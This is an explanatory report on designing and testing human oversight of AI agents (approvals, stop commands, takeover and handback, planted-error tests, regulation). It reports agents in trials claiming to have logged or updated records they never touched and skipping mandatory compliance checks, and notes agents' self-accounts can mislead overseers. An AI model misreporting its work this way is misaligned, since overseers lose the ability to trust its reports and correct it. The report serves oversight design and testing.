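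Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 cases, the approval didn't cover the action that ran. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script. LangChain and OpenHands, two toolkits for building agents, also run approved calls without rechecking that the approval is still valid.

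A recheck has to find a single approval that meets every condition. Suppose the clerk's Monday approval was for the old bank account. On Tuesday a manager approves payment to the new account, then withdraws that approval. A check that tests the conditions separately could find one approval still in force (the clerk's) and one that matches the current account (the manager's), and release the money even though no approval for the new account is in force. Santos-Grueiro's design requires one approval to meet all the conditions, and the service checks this in the same operation that makes the change. This added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

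Bindschaedler and colleagues go further and store each approval with a fingerprint of the approved item, the evidence the reviewer saw and the version of the company's policy. Any later change to the item invalidates the approval. An auditor could then check whether the clerk's screen ever showed the second Meridian. They have tested the design only on synthetic workflows and replayed records of past decisions, so its effect on a working office is unknown.

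Approvals and open requests should also expire. Khan demonstrated a timer that rejects a held action if nobody decides in time, and a genuine approval that arrives later has no effect. Joshi objects to automatic answers because a timeout that denies the request "answers for the person". A harness can satisfy both by closing the request and recording that it expired. If the log showed a rejection instead, the agent might conclude that the clerk had ruled out the supplier.

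### The states of a run

Together, these rules define a small set of states. The harness must track which state the run is in, because the same tool call may be acceptable in one state but not in another.

| State | What may take effect | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Actions that need no approval, and actions with a valid one | *Paused* when an action needs approval; *safe state* when someone presses Stop |
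| Paused | Nothing that needs approval; lookups may continue | *Resumed* after a yes, *rejected* after a no, *under human control* if someone takes over, *safe state* if nobody answers in time |
| Rejected | Anything permitted except the rejected action, even if the agent submits it again | *Running* if the agent has another option, otherwise *safe state* |
| Under human control | Only what the person does | *Resumed* when the person hands the task back |
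| Resumed | Nothing until the harness has rechecked the approval and the facts | *Running* if they still hold, otherwise *paused* with a new request |
| Safe state | Nothing | *Under human control* or *resumed*, when a person decides |

*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system for scientific agents in which a stop command reaches every helper agent and every running tool. The system saves the conversation and files before it starts waiting, so a crash during a long pause loses nothing. If the system doesn't accept an answer to a request, the run stays paused.

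Joshi adds that a stop should withdraw all open approval requests. Otherwise a clerk could press Stop, later click "Allow" on an old request still on the screen, and release the payment. The harness should also log each side effect before starting it. If the system then crashes, the harness can mark the payment "outcome unknown, check before repeating" instead of assuming it failed.

The system should run the same check after someone presses Stop and before it enters the safe state. If the Meridian payment was already on its way when the clerk pressed the button, the screen should show the payment as in transit until the bank confirms what happened.

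The safe state depends on the task. An unpaid invoice can usually wait overnight without harm, but after its due date the company may owe a late fee. An unanswered approval request should therefore go to someone else, such as the purchasing manager, a few days before the invoice is due.

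## How does a person take over from an agent and hand back?

Stopping the agent is only the start of a takeover. Someone then has to work out what the agent has done, finish or repair the task, and often return it to the agent. This takes six stages:

| Stage | What happens | In the Meridian case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent, a rule or a person decides that a person should take control | The agent finds two matching suppliers and can't choose |
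| Notice | The request reaches someone | A message appears on the clerk's screen |
| Acknowledgement | That person accepts control | The clerk clicks "Take over" |
| Understanding | The person learns what state the task is in | The clerk learns that there are two Meridians and that the agent has already emailed one of them |
| Competent control | The person makes sound decisions and carries them out | The clerk finds out who sent the invoice and pays that company |
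| Handback | The agent resumes with an up-to-date picture | The agent learns of the payment and closes the invoice |

Clicking "Take over" completes only the first three. The harness can log the click, so a company can easily report that a person took control within ten seconds. But the agent has stopped working on the problem, and the clerk may not yet know about the second supplier.

### What driving research measured

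The most thorough research on takeovers concerns partly automated cars, whose drivers may be doing something else when they have to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from the car's request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

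Part of this range reflects how much time the drivers had. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Drivers who aren't in a hurry check their mirrors and adjust their position first, so a slow takeover isn't necessarily a bad one. Comparisons within the same studies show what else mattered:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time limit instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
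| Holding a device instead of having free hands | +1.33 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Audible alert instead of a purely visual one (five or fewer studies) | −1.41 s |

These times measure when drivers first acted, not how well they drove. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and the averages leave out drivers who never responded. Some of the fastest responses were dangerous because drivers under pressure braked or steered too hard.

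*How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover* reports a simulator experiment in which 17.9% to 25.6% of participants who were busy with another task took control before they looked back at the road, so for a moment neither the car nor the driver was monitoring it. Fewer than 2.6% did so when the car had asked them beforehand to monitor the road. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes another study in which some drivers braked but could do nothing else to avoid a collision. According to *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, drivers' perception, decisions and control recover gradually after an emergency takeover, and some drivers need much longer than others.

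A takeover request can also come too late. In real-car tests, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that two cars alerted the driver only about half a second before leaving the lane, roughly a fifth of the average takeover time.

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and concluded that giving drivers more time to take over helps up to a point, after which results get worse. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm, for example. They propose that the car predict how long this driver will need in this situation and add a buffer. An average would be a poor prediction because a minority of drivers take far longer than the rest.

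### What a car must do if the driver doesn't respond

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without input from the driver. It sets out what happens before, during and after a takeover request:

1. The car monitors whether the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking and head movement. If it can't confirm this, it warns the driver, and within 15 seconds it requests a takeover.
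2. The request is called a "transition demand". The car switches off any entertainment on its own displays and keeps driving.
3. Within 4 seconds, it makes the warning stronger.
4. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can reach.
5. The car doesn't move again without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the next engine start.

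After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once. For a foreseeable event, such as a motorway exit, it must request a takeover early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds.

The car must also make sure that the driver has control of the steering when the system switches off, for example by checking that they are holding the wheel. This check is stricter than requiring a click, but a driver can hold the wheel without understanding the traffic.

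### Which lessons apply to software

The driving times don't apply to software. An agent can usually stop in the middle of an invoice without harm, and the clerk can spend ten minutes reading. Waiting does more damage if a customer is on the line, a website is down, or the agent has cancelled a flight but not yet booked the replacement.

Software can also be harder to understand than a road. A driver who looks up sees most of what matters, but a clerk who takes over a task involving an inbox, a supplier list and a bank sees only one screen. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that important information may be hidden, delayed or out of date.

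The agent's log may be too long to help a person taking over. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, Data & Society, July 2026) gives an example in which researchers asked five cooperating agents which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need about half an hour to read them.

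Three lessons from driving do carry over to agents. People need a warning before they have to act, the system should keep things safe until they are ready, and it needs a fallback that works without them. Sometimes the system shouldn't request a takeover. *Post-Takeover Proficiency* cites two studies that found drivers could hardly regain stable control in some situations and recommended that the car stop instead. If a half-finished booking expires in two minutes, an agent should probably follow a fallback that someone approved in advance instead of handing the problem to a person who has never seen it.

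### Takeover in current products

In July 2025, ChatGPT agent succeeded Operator, the OpenAI browser agent described earlier. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI promised users "you're always in control" and said they could take over the browser at any point.

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes how users took control from the agent and handed it back. The agent captured no screenshots while the user had control, which protected passwords but presumably also kept the agent from seeing what the user changed. After the handback, the agent tried to continue from its earlier state, but sometimes had to set up the run again or ask the user to take over again. The browser kept its cookies, so the agent could stay logged in to a website long after the user had finished.

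OpenAI has since closed the Operator site and replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work. At launch, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the new agent worked on public web pages in the background and paused when it needed information or confirmation. It stopped altogether if a website required a login or payment.

OpenAI added logins in August 2026. A secure form sends the user's password straight to the remote browser, so the model never sees it. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the reviewer couldn't get the login to work in Safari on a Mac. At times the agent requested a manual takeover, but the interface had frozen or the login panel didn't appear. On an iPhone, the reviewer took over successfully to complete a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. This is one person's experience with a new feature, but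 it shows that a takeover can fail before the person does anything.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that involves the user from the start. In the first phase, called "co-planning", the agent asks about anything unclear and writes a plan in ordinary language, which the user can edit and has to accept. The agent then works in a browser inside the same window, and the user gains control as soon as they intervene in it. In the paper's example, an employee booking a shuttle to work picks a different seat in the agent's browser. Later the agent calls the employee back to enter payment details.

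While users have control, Magentic-UI reminds them to tell the agent about any changes. The handback therefore depends partly on what they remember to mention.

To keep interruptions to a minimum, Magentic-UI lets its lead agent ask the user a question or request help during a task only after the other agents have failed. Mozannar and colleagues chose this rule after informal testing, and acknowledge that they had no reliable measure of the right moment to interrupt. Under this rule, the lead agent might not ask for help in the Meridian case, because an agent that picks the wrong supplier and prepares a valid payment hasn't noticed any failure.

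### The handoff record

A clerk who takes over needs something much shorter than a log. A handoff record could fit on one screen:

| Entry | In the Meridian case | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pay invoice 4471 once, to the company that sent it | The harness copies the clerk's instruction |
| Actions taken, and whether anyone can undo them | Prepared a €48,000 payment to the Cork company (the clerk can delete it). Emailed that company to say payment is coming (the clerk can only send a correction). No money has left the bank. | The harness, from its log and the bank's records |
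| Open questions | Which Meridian sent the invoice? The purchasing manager probably knows. | The agent |
| Assumptions | Cork is likelier because it sent an invoice last month | The agent |
| Live credentials | A bank login that can send payments until 6 pm, suspended during the takeover | The harness |
| Deadline | Friday at 5 pm, then a late fee | The agent, with a link to the invoice |

The harness should fill in whatever it can check, because an agent's account of its own work may be wrong. Passi and Singh warn that these accounts can be incomplete or misleading in ways that are hard to detect. The agent has to report some of its assumptions itself, but the clerk should be able to open the evidence for each one.

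The entry on credentials is easy to forget, but if the agent keeps its bank login during the takeover, the agent and the clerk could both pay the invoice. The email matters too, because the Cork company may now expect €48,000 that the clerk is about to send to Leeds.

Driving research gives some indirect support for writing these things down. *Highly automated driving* examined which personal abilities helped drivers avoid a collision during a takeover. Working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, mattered most, ahead of driving experience. A good record leaves the clerk with less to remember, but office work may depend on different abilities.

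### Handing the task back

Suppose the clerk calls the purchasing manager, learns that the Leeds company delivered the goods, and pays it by hand. The agent's saved state still contains a payment to Cork that is waiting to go out. A safe handback would take five steps:

1. The clerk records the decision and the reason: "Leeds sent it. Purchasing confirmed."
2. The harness compares the payments, supplier records and emails with their state before the takeover. This catches changes that the clerk forgot to mention.
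3. The harness cancels any approvals that no longer apply.
4. The agent reads the current records and proposes its next step.
5. The clerk accepts it, and the harness restores only the access that this step requires.

An approval should lapse if the person has already done what it allowed, or has changed a fact it relied on. In this case, the approval to pay Cork lapses. An approval to archive the invoice after payment can stand, because the clerk changed nothing it depended on. A standing permission to pay Cork's invoices without asking should go back to the clerk for review, because whoever granted it may have confused the two companies.

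The gate described in the previous section might not prevent a double payment here. It detects repeats by their identifier, and a payment the clerk makes on the bank's website doesn't have one. Unless the harness marks the invoice as settled, the agent could resume and send another €48,000 to Cork.

### When nobody answers

The car regulation's sequence is also useful for agents: make a request, make it more urgent, and then use a fallback. The agent has to make the first request early enough to leave time for the later steps.

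For the Meridian invoice, suppose the clerk answers nearly all requests within four working hours, and reaching the purchasing manager can take another two. With a buffer of one eight-hour working day, the agent should make its request 14 working hours before the deadline. If the invoice is due on Friday at 5 pm and the office opens at 9 am, the agent should make its request on Thursday at 11 am.

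If the clerk hasn't answered by 3 pm, the request goes to a second contact, who needs the same record and the authority to act on it. On Friday morning it goes to the finance director. If nobody has answered by 5 pm, the payment stays unsent, the request expires, and the company accepts the late fee. Passi and Singh similarly recommend that organisations specify in advance who can stop an agent, withdraw its credentials and inspect its records.

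Other tasks need a different fallback. A car has to brake before it can stand still, and an agent may also have to do something before it can safely wait:

| Situation | Possible fallback |
|---|---|
| A customer is waiting in a chat | Tell the customer when a person will reply, and put the case in that person's queue |
| A new release has broken a website | Restore the last working version, if someone approved this in advance |
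| The agent has cancelled a flight but not booked the new one | Hold a seat on the new flight if the airline allows it, and alert a second contact |

Fast responses also require more staff than the workload suggests. If a company's agents need 12 takeovers an hour, and each takes ten minutes, this adds up to two hours of work every hour. Two people would have no slack, and the queue would tend to keep growing. Erlang's formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives these waits for larger teams:

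| People on duty | Average wait | Requests that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.4 minutes | 16% |
| 4 | 52 seconds | 2% |
| 5 | 12 seconds | 0.3% |

With four people on duty, each is busy only half the time. If they fill the gaps with other work, they may respond more slowly, as drivers holding a device did. The formula also applies only if requests arrive independently, but a failure at the bank could stop every payment agent at once. Designing tasks that can wait until morning is much cheaper than keeping four people on duty around the clock, which takes about 17 full-time employees (4 × 168 ÷ 40), not counting holidays and sick leave.

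### Do products ask too much of their users?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that companies make users responsible for oversight without giving them the means to do it well. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging each step like an expert and tracking a long stream of plans and tool calls. The paper also extends Bainbridge's argument about lost skills to AI agents and makes the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer".

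They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve plans that read smoothly, developers treat those approvals during training as a sign of quality, and later agents produce plans that are even easier to approve without thinking.

Passi and Singh reach a similar view of products through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know the agent's limits, can see what it is doing, and have enough control over it. They observe that products tend to provide ways to intervene, such as approval prompts, but neglect people's need to know the agent's limits and see what it is doing.

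In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly first, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. Someone who took over with just the result would have built on a faulty analysis.

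The criticism of products is well supported, since the interface studies described earlier also found that people lacked the information they needed. The claim about lost skills is less certain, because Mitchell and colleagues' position paper relies largely on research into other kinds of automation and AI use. For example, it cites a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That finding doesn't show a lasting loss of skill, and writing an essay is quite different from supervising an agent. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. Passi co-wrote both works and the developer interview study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, so these sources are not fully independent.

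Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents differ from search engines because the user has to authorise an agent's actions as the work proceeds, whereas a search engine returns results for the user to judge. This is their reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines.

A stronger reply is that people don't need to watch everything if the system involves them at the right moments. In the biology laboratory, the lead researcher checked one analysis with a plot of a fly's left and right legs. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't do this, the researcher can see that something has gone wrong without reading the agent's log. The driving experiment with an early request to monitor the road also suggests that a well-timed prompt can restore attention.

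The critics accept much of this. Passi and Singh recommend showing users a few useful cues instead of every detail, and Mitchell and colleagues want to save people's attention for decisions that need human judgement. But selective checks miss any error that doesn't show up in what is checked. The lead researcher gave the example of a program that starts counting video frames at one when the data starts at zero. Every label then goes with the wrong frame, but the plot still looks normal. A warning about two matching suppliers would also miss a supplier with the wrong bank account.

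Selective intervention also gives people less practice, which could make skill loss worse. To counter this, Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, along with breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. In the driving studies, people took over about a second faster the second time, which is limited support for practice. An accounts department could have each clerk process a few invoices by hand every week, including some that require a phone call to find the right supplier.

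## How should oversight mechanisms be tested, and what do regulators require?

An agent can complete its tasks while its oversight mechanisms are broken. If nobody presses Stop while the agent handles 1,000 invoices, the results look the same whether or not the button works. Task success also can't show whether a clerk would notice a wrong payee or how quickly the purchasing manager could take over.

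A helpful-looking final answer can hide mistakes in how the agent did the work. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) reports 470 trials of 50 turns each on agents for finance, healthcare and code generation. Some agents said they had logged or updated something when they had not called the tool for it, and some skipped mandatory compliance checks. Their final answers looked helpful, so a grader who read only those would have missed both problems. A grader can find them by comparing the answers with the log of tool calls. In the Meridian case, the agent might pay the right company but report that it had checked a delivery note it never opened.

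### A measure for each mechanism

| Mechanism | What to measure | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Ambiguous cases in which the agent doesn't ask (missed escalations), and clear cases in which it does (needless ones) | Give the agent old invoices whose supplier the company now knows |
| Review | The catch rate, and the share of correct proposals that the clerk rejects | Plant wrong proposals among the real ones |
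| Stopping | Side effects that land after a stop | Press Stop during payments to a test bank |
| Taking over | Time to acknowledgement and time to competent control | Hold unannounced drills |
| Handoff | Facts that the person is missing or gets wrong | Question the clerk about the state of the task |
| Waiting | Losses while nobody is in control | Leave requests unanswered in a copy of the system |

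For the first test, the company can remove the tax number from some of the old invoices so that two suppliers match. It should report missed and needless escalations separately, rather than combine them in a score such as Ask-F1, because they don't cost the same. With the costs used earlier, a missed escalation on an ambiguous invoice costs €480 on average and a needless one costs €20. If an agent gets 10% of each kind of invoice wrong, on 200 ambiguous invoices and 800 clear ones, its 20 missed escalations cost €9,600 and its 80 needless ones cost €1,600.

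Stop tests should cover all four of the conditions described earlier, including rejected actions and repeats after a resume. If the payment tool is running for 1% of the agent's working time, only about three of 300 stops at random moments would hit it, so the tester should press Stop while a payment is under way. The tester should take the count from the test bank's records, because a harness can show "cancelled" while a tool is still finishing its work.

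For takeovers, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring whether the agent asked for help at the right time, how long the person took to acknowledge the request and gain competent control, what information they received, whether the task's state was preserved, and what the agent did in the meantime. Testers need an observable definition of competent control, such as the moment when the clerk can correctly say which payments have gone out, what is still undecided and what should happen next.

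The same questions show what information was lost in the handoff. If the clerk doesn't know that the agent emailed the Cork company, the tester should check whether the handoff record mentioned the email. If the record left it out, the harness needs fixing. Otherwise, the record may be too long or badly arranged.

As in the driving studies, average response times leave out people who never respond. A company should therefore also report how many requests got a response before the deadline and how long the slowest tenth of responses took.

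### Making planted errors realistic

A planted-error test puts a wrong proposal in the reviewer's queue, prevents it from running and records whether the reviewer notices. *Agent Reliability Profiles* calls this "habituation testing" because it is meant to reveal whether reviewers have got used to saying yes.

Errors planted to test oversight should resemble the agent's real mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted wrong figures in drafts that an AI reviewer had to check. Some figures came from an old period or another company, some covered the year to date instead of the right period, and some had two digits swapped. The equivalents for invoices would be last month's amount, another supplier's bank account, a running total, and €84,000 instead of €48,000. Audits and supplier complaints can show which mistakes the agent makes most often.

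The catch rate depends heavily on how hard the planted errors are to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had made wrong on purpose. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings overall, but the rate rose from 29% for ratings off by two points to 41% for three and 55% for four. A company could therefore nearly double its reported catch rate by planting four-point errors instead of two-point ones.

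The experts also disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, a clerk reviewing the 1,000 invoices in the earlier example would stop 26 of the 60 wrong payments and 94 of the 940 correct ones. The test therefore needs correct proposals too, including some that look unusual. For example, a clerk shouldn't get credit for rejecting a payment to a supplier that really has changed its bank account.

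Omissions may be the hardest errors to catch. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI review systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. People may do better or worse than these systems, but the request "Pay Meridian Ltd €48,000?" has the same kind of flaw because it leaves out the second supplier.

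A company can plant this error in two versions of the request, one that mentions the other Meridian and one that doesn't. If clerks catch the error only when the request mentions the other Meridian, the problem is in the request, and more training for the clerks is unlikely to fix it.

Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors match the errors in real papers. A company has the same problem, because it can only plant the kinds of mistake it knows about. It should check its catch rate against audits of approved payments, which can reveal kinds of mistake it never thought to plant.

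### Running the test safely

A planted payment must not reach the bank, even if the clerk approves it. A safe test could work like this:

1. The harness marks the proposal as a test before the clerk sees it. The mark is invisible to the clerk.
2. The clerk reviews it in the usual queue.
3. The harness records the decision and the time it took, and sends nothing to the bank.
4. If the clerk rejects the proposal, the harness immediately reveals that it was a test. Otherwise the clerk might phone the supplier or freeze its account.
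5. The harness keeps the result out of the company's payment records and approval statistics.

In Anthropic's trial, only the text of the prompt changed, so if a tester approved the dangerous command, the original could still run. This wouldn't be acceptable for payments, because the harness would make a different payment from the one the clerk approved. If a planted proposal replaces a real one, the harness should hold the real one and show it to the clerk later.

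Before the first live test, the company should automatically approve a batch of planted payments and confirm that none is actually paid. The test is safer still if the part of the harness that handles planted payments has no access to the bank.

The planted errors should come at random times throughout the shift. If they all came at 9 am, the test would miss any decline in the catch rate later in the day. Clerks will also learn any other pattern in the planted errors, such as round amounts or a supplier that appears only in tests. To check for such patterns, testers can give a colleague a mix of planted errors and real past errors. If the colleague can tell them apart, the clerks probably can too.

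Too many planted errors can change how people work. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer's instructions included how common errors were. They counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines (27 minutes) was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts (27 ÷ 600 minutes) contained an error. Over 540 sessions, the reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose. It fixed the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it (20 out of 20), and missed errors because it didn't look.

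Clerks may respond in a similar way. Suppose a clerk reviews 100 payments a day and the agent gets one wrong. Planting one more error doubles the number the clerk encounters. If that makes the clerk more careful, the measured catch rate will be higher than the clerk's normal rate. The problem grows as the agent improves, because real errors become rarer while the test still needs as many planted ones.

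Feedback also affects the result, since programmers in the experiment described earlier caught more hidden defects after they saw how they had done. The company should therefore wait until the end of a round to tell clerks what they missed. *Agent Reliability Profiles* adds that these tests need labour protections and safeguards against using them to punish people. Clerks who could lose a bonus over one missed error would have good reason to reject any doubtful payment, which would raise the catch rate but also delay many correct payments.

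### How many trials a claim needs

If a clerk catches a share c of errors, the chance of catching n in a row is cⁿ. A clerk who catches exactly 90% has a 5.2% chance of catching 28 in a row and a 4.7% chance of catching 29. So 29 catches without a miss support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the clerk catches at least 90% of errors.

This is a hard test to pass. Even a clerk who catches 95% of errors would get through 29 without a miss only 23% of the time. Allowing a miss or two makes the test fairer but longer:

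| Misses allowed | Planted errors needed | Chance of passing with a true catch rate of 95% | With 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 98% |

A clerk who fails may therefore still be a good reviewer. The result only means that the company can't yet claim 90%.

The company has to choose the number of trials before testing starts. A clerk who catches 85% of errors has less than a 1% chance of catching the first 29, but about a one in five chance of catching 29 in a row at some point in 200 trials. If the company kept testing until it found such a streak, it would wrongly accept the 90% claim for many clerks.

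Comparisons need larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, like the one in Anthropic's trial, a company would need about 100 planted errors early in the shift and another 100 late in it. Ten clerks who each see one planted error a day could reach that total in about four weeks.

Stop tests are meant to show that failures are rare. If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 stops without a failure, the company can say that at most about 1% of stops fail. To claim 0.1%, it would need 3,000, which is practical for software because a program can run the trials automatically.

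These formulas assume independent trials that resemble real use. Stopping the same tool at the same moment 300 times provides little more evidence than stopping it once. Similarly, 29 catches by one careful clerk are weak evidence about the clerk who works at weekends.

### What approval logs can add

Planted errors take effort, so a company may prefer the signs of real review that *Agent Reliability Profiles* looks for in approval logs. Approval time, edit rate and rejection rate are all cheap to collect, but each can mislead in both directions:

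| Signal | Why it can be low although the review is careful | Why it can be high although the review is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Approval time | The clerk knows the supplier well | The clerk left the request open during a phone call |
| Edit rate | The agent rarely makes mistakes | The clerk corrects spelling but never checks the payee |
| Rejection rate | The agent rarely makes mistakes | The clerk rejects correct payments that look unfamiliar |

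If an agent makes one mistake in 1,000 payments, a clerk who reviews 500 payments a week and catches every error would have nothing to reject in 61% of weeks.

Comparing review times across requests reveals more than averaging them. If a clerk spends four seconds on both a routine €50 bill and a first payment of €48,000 to a new bank account, there is good reason to suspect the clerk isn't checking. But clerks who know the company times them can wait before they click. Logs are probably most useful for deciding where to plant errors.

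### The Agent Reliability Profile

*Agent Reliability Profiles*, a working draft from September 2026, proposes a standard way to state and test how reliable an agent is in financial services. Three of its six authors work with MLCommons, a non-profit that sponsors the proposal, and one of the three is a former acting head of the US bank regulator OCC.

A Profile makes a bounded claim, which says that an agent works reliably under stated conditions and nothing more. The draft writes these conditions as

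S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

D is the deployment, meaning the particular model, harness, tools and logins a company uses. T is the autonomy tier, O the agent's intended setting, A⁺ the actions it may take, A⁻ the actions it may not take, and C the controls around it. For the invoice agent, a claim might read: "The agent is reliable at tier T2 for supplier invoices up to €50,000 if it may read records and prepare payments but not change bank accounts, a clerk approves every payment, and there is a complete log."

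Each part of the claim can turn out to be false. For example, if the agent's login allows it to change a supplier's bank account, the claim about its actions is false even if the agent has never done so.

The autonomy tier depends on what the agent does and on what happens when it can't continue:

| Tier | What the agent does | What happens when it can't continue | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
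| T0 | Reads and suggests | A person is doing the task anyway | Lists the matching suppliers |
| T1 | Takes single actions that a person requests | The person carries on | Drafts one email to a supplier |
| T2 | Carries out several steps, with a person's approval for every material action | The person carries on | Prepares the payment and shows the clerk which account will receive it |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure or meets a listed hazard | A person takes over after a handoff | Pays clear invoices and asks when two suppliers match |
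| T4 | Acts without approval, within limits that software enforces | The system enters a tested safe state and notifies a person afterwards | Pays small invoices from known suppliers and leaves the rest unpaid |

A deployment that doesn't specify its limits, or what happens when the agent can't continue, gets the label U, for "unprofiled".

The draft assigns tiers based on evidence rather than software settings. If the approval log shows that reviewers accept proposals by reflex, the deployment moves from T2 to T3, even if the software still requires approval for every action. This prevents a company from claiming human control just because it has an approval button. The company would then have to test how well people take over, because the draft considers takeover the source of risk at T3.

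But T3 may be too generous in the Meridian case. A T3 agent asks for help when it is unsure, while the Meridian agent silently guesses. If its clerk approves by reflex, nobody deals with the doubt, so U would arguably be more accurate. A higher tier also isn't always more dangerous. According to the draft, a well-designed T4 system with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 system that relies on an inattentive person.

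The evidence behind a Profile has three levels of assurance:

- At **Level 1**, the company compiles the claim from its own documents and settings, and a named owner signs it. Nobody runs any tests.
- At **Level 2**, the company tests the agent in its own environment.
- At **Level 3**, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests.

The tier, the setting, the actions and the controls each get a level, and the overall level is the lowest of the four. If an independent assessor has verified everything except the autonomy tier, which the company has only asserted, the whole Profile is Level 1. Strong security tests therefore can't make up for untested reviewers. Some conditions, called floors, are pass or fail, and failing one blocks the Profile regardless of the average result. Results from a shared test environment get a separate label, and readers can compare them between companies.

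Changes that normally void a Profile include moving to a new setting, permitting more consequential actions, removing an important control, and switching to a new model or harness that could alter the behaviour the company tested. A Profile also expires, after at most one month in the draft's two examples, which can be too short for planted-error tests. A clerk who sees one planted error a day needs 29 working days, or nearly six weeks, to complete the shortest test of a 90% catch rate. Five clerks together could finish in six days, but the result would measure the team's catch rate, not each clerk's.

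The draft is a proposal with illustrative examples. Nobody has yet shown whether two reviewers would assign the same tier to the same agent, which approval patterns prove careful review, or whether planted-error tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. The draft sets no threshold for "reflexive" approval and doesn't say who would qualify as an independent assessor, and the shared test environment doesn't exist yet.

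### Do current rules require proof that oversight works?

A rule can require a person's involvement or evidence that this involvement prevents errors. Four official efforts are relevant to this distinction: Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the US bank guidance SR 26-2, Singapore's guidance on agents, and the agent standards work at NIST, the US standards agency.

| | Status | Must a person be involved? | Must anyone show that oversight works? |
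|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Binding for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Yes | It must be effective, but the article sets no test or threshold |
| SR 26-2 | Non-binding, and excludes AI agents | No | No |
| Singapore's guidance, including SAFR | Recommendations and an industry framework | Recommended for some actions | No |
| NIST's agent standards work | In progress | No | No |

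The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively" while these are in use. The system's design must enable them to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it in a safe state, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A clerk's presence wouldn't meet this requirement if the clerk couldn't understand or override the system. Even a clerk who is aware of automation bias can still approve an incorrect output.

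The article's most specific requirement covers systems that identify people remotely by their face or other physical features. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Even this rule sets only the number of reviewers and doesn't require measuring how many false matches they catch.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by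 August 2030 regardless. Whether an existing agent has to comply may depend largely on whether giving it a new model counts as a significant change. An agent that only pays supplier invoices would probably not be high-risk.

The standards may eventually define what counts as effective oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German standards body's edition of a draft European standard on human oversight. It lists clauses on testing for automation bias, reaction times, overload and the transition to a safe state. According to DIN, the public could comment until 7 October 2026, so the final version may differ.

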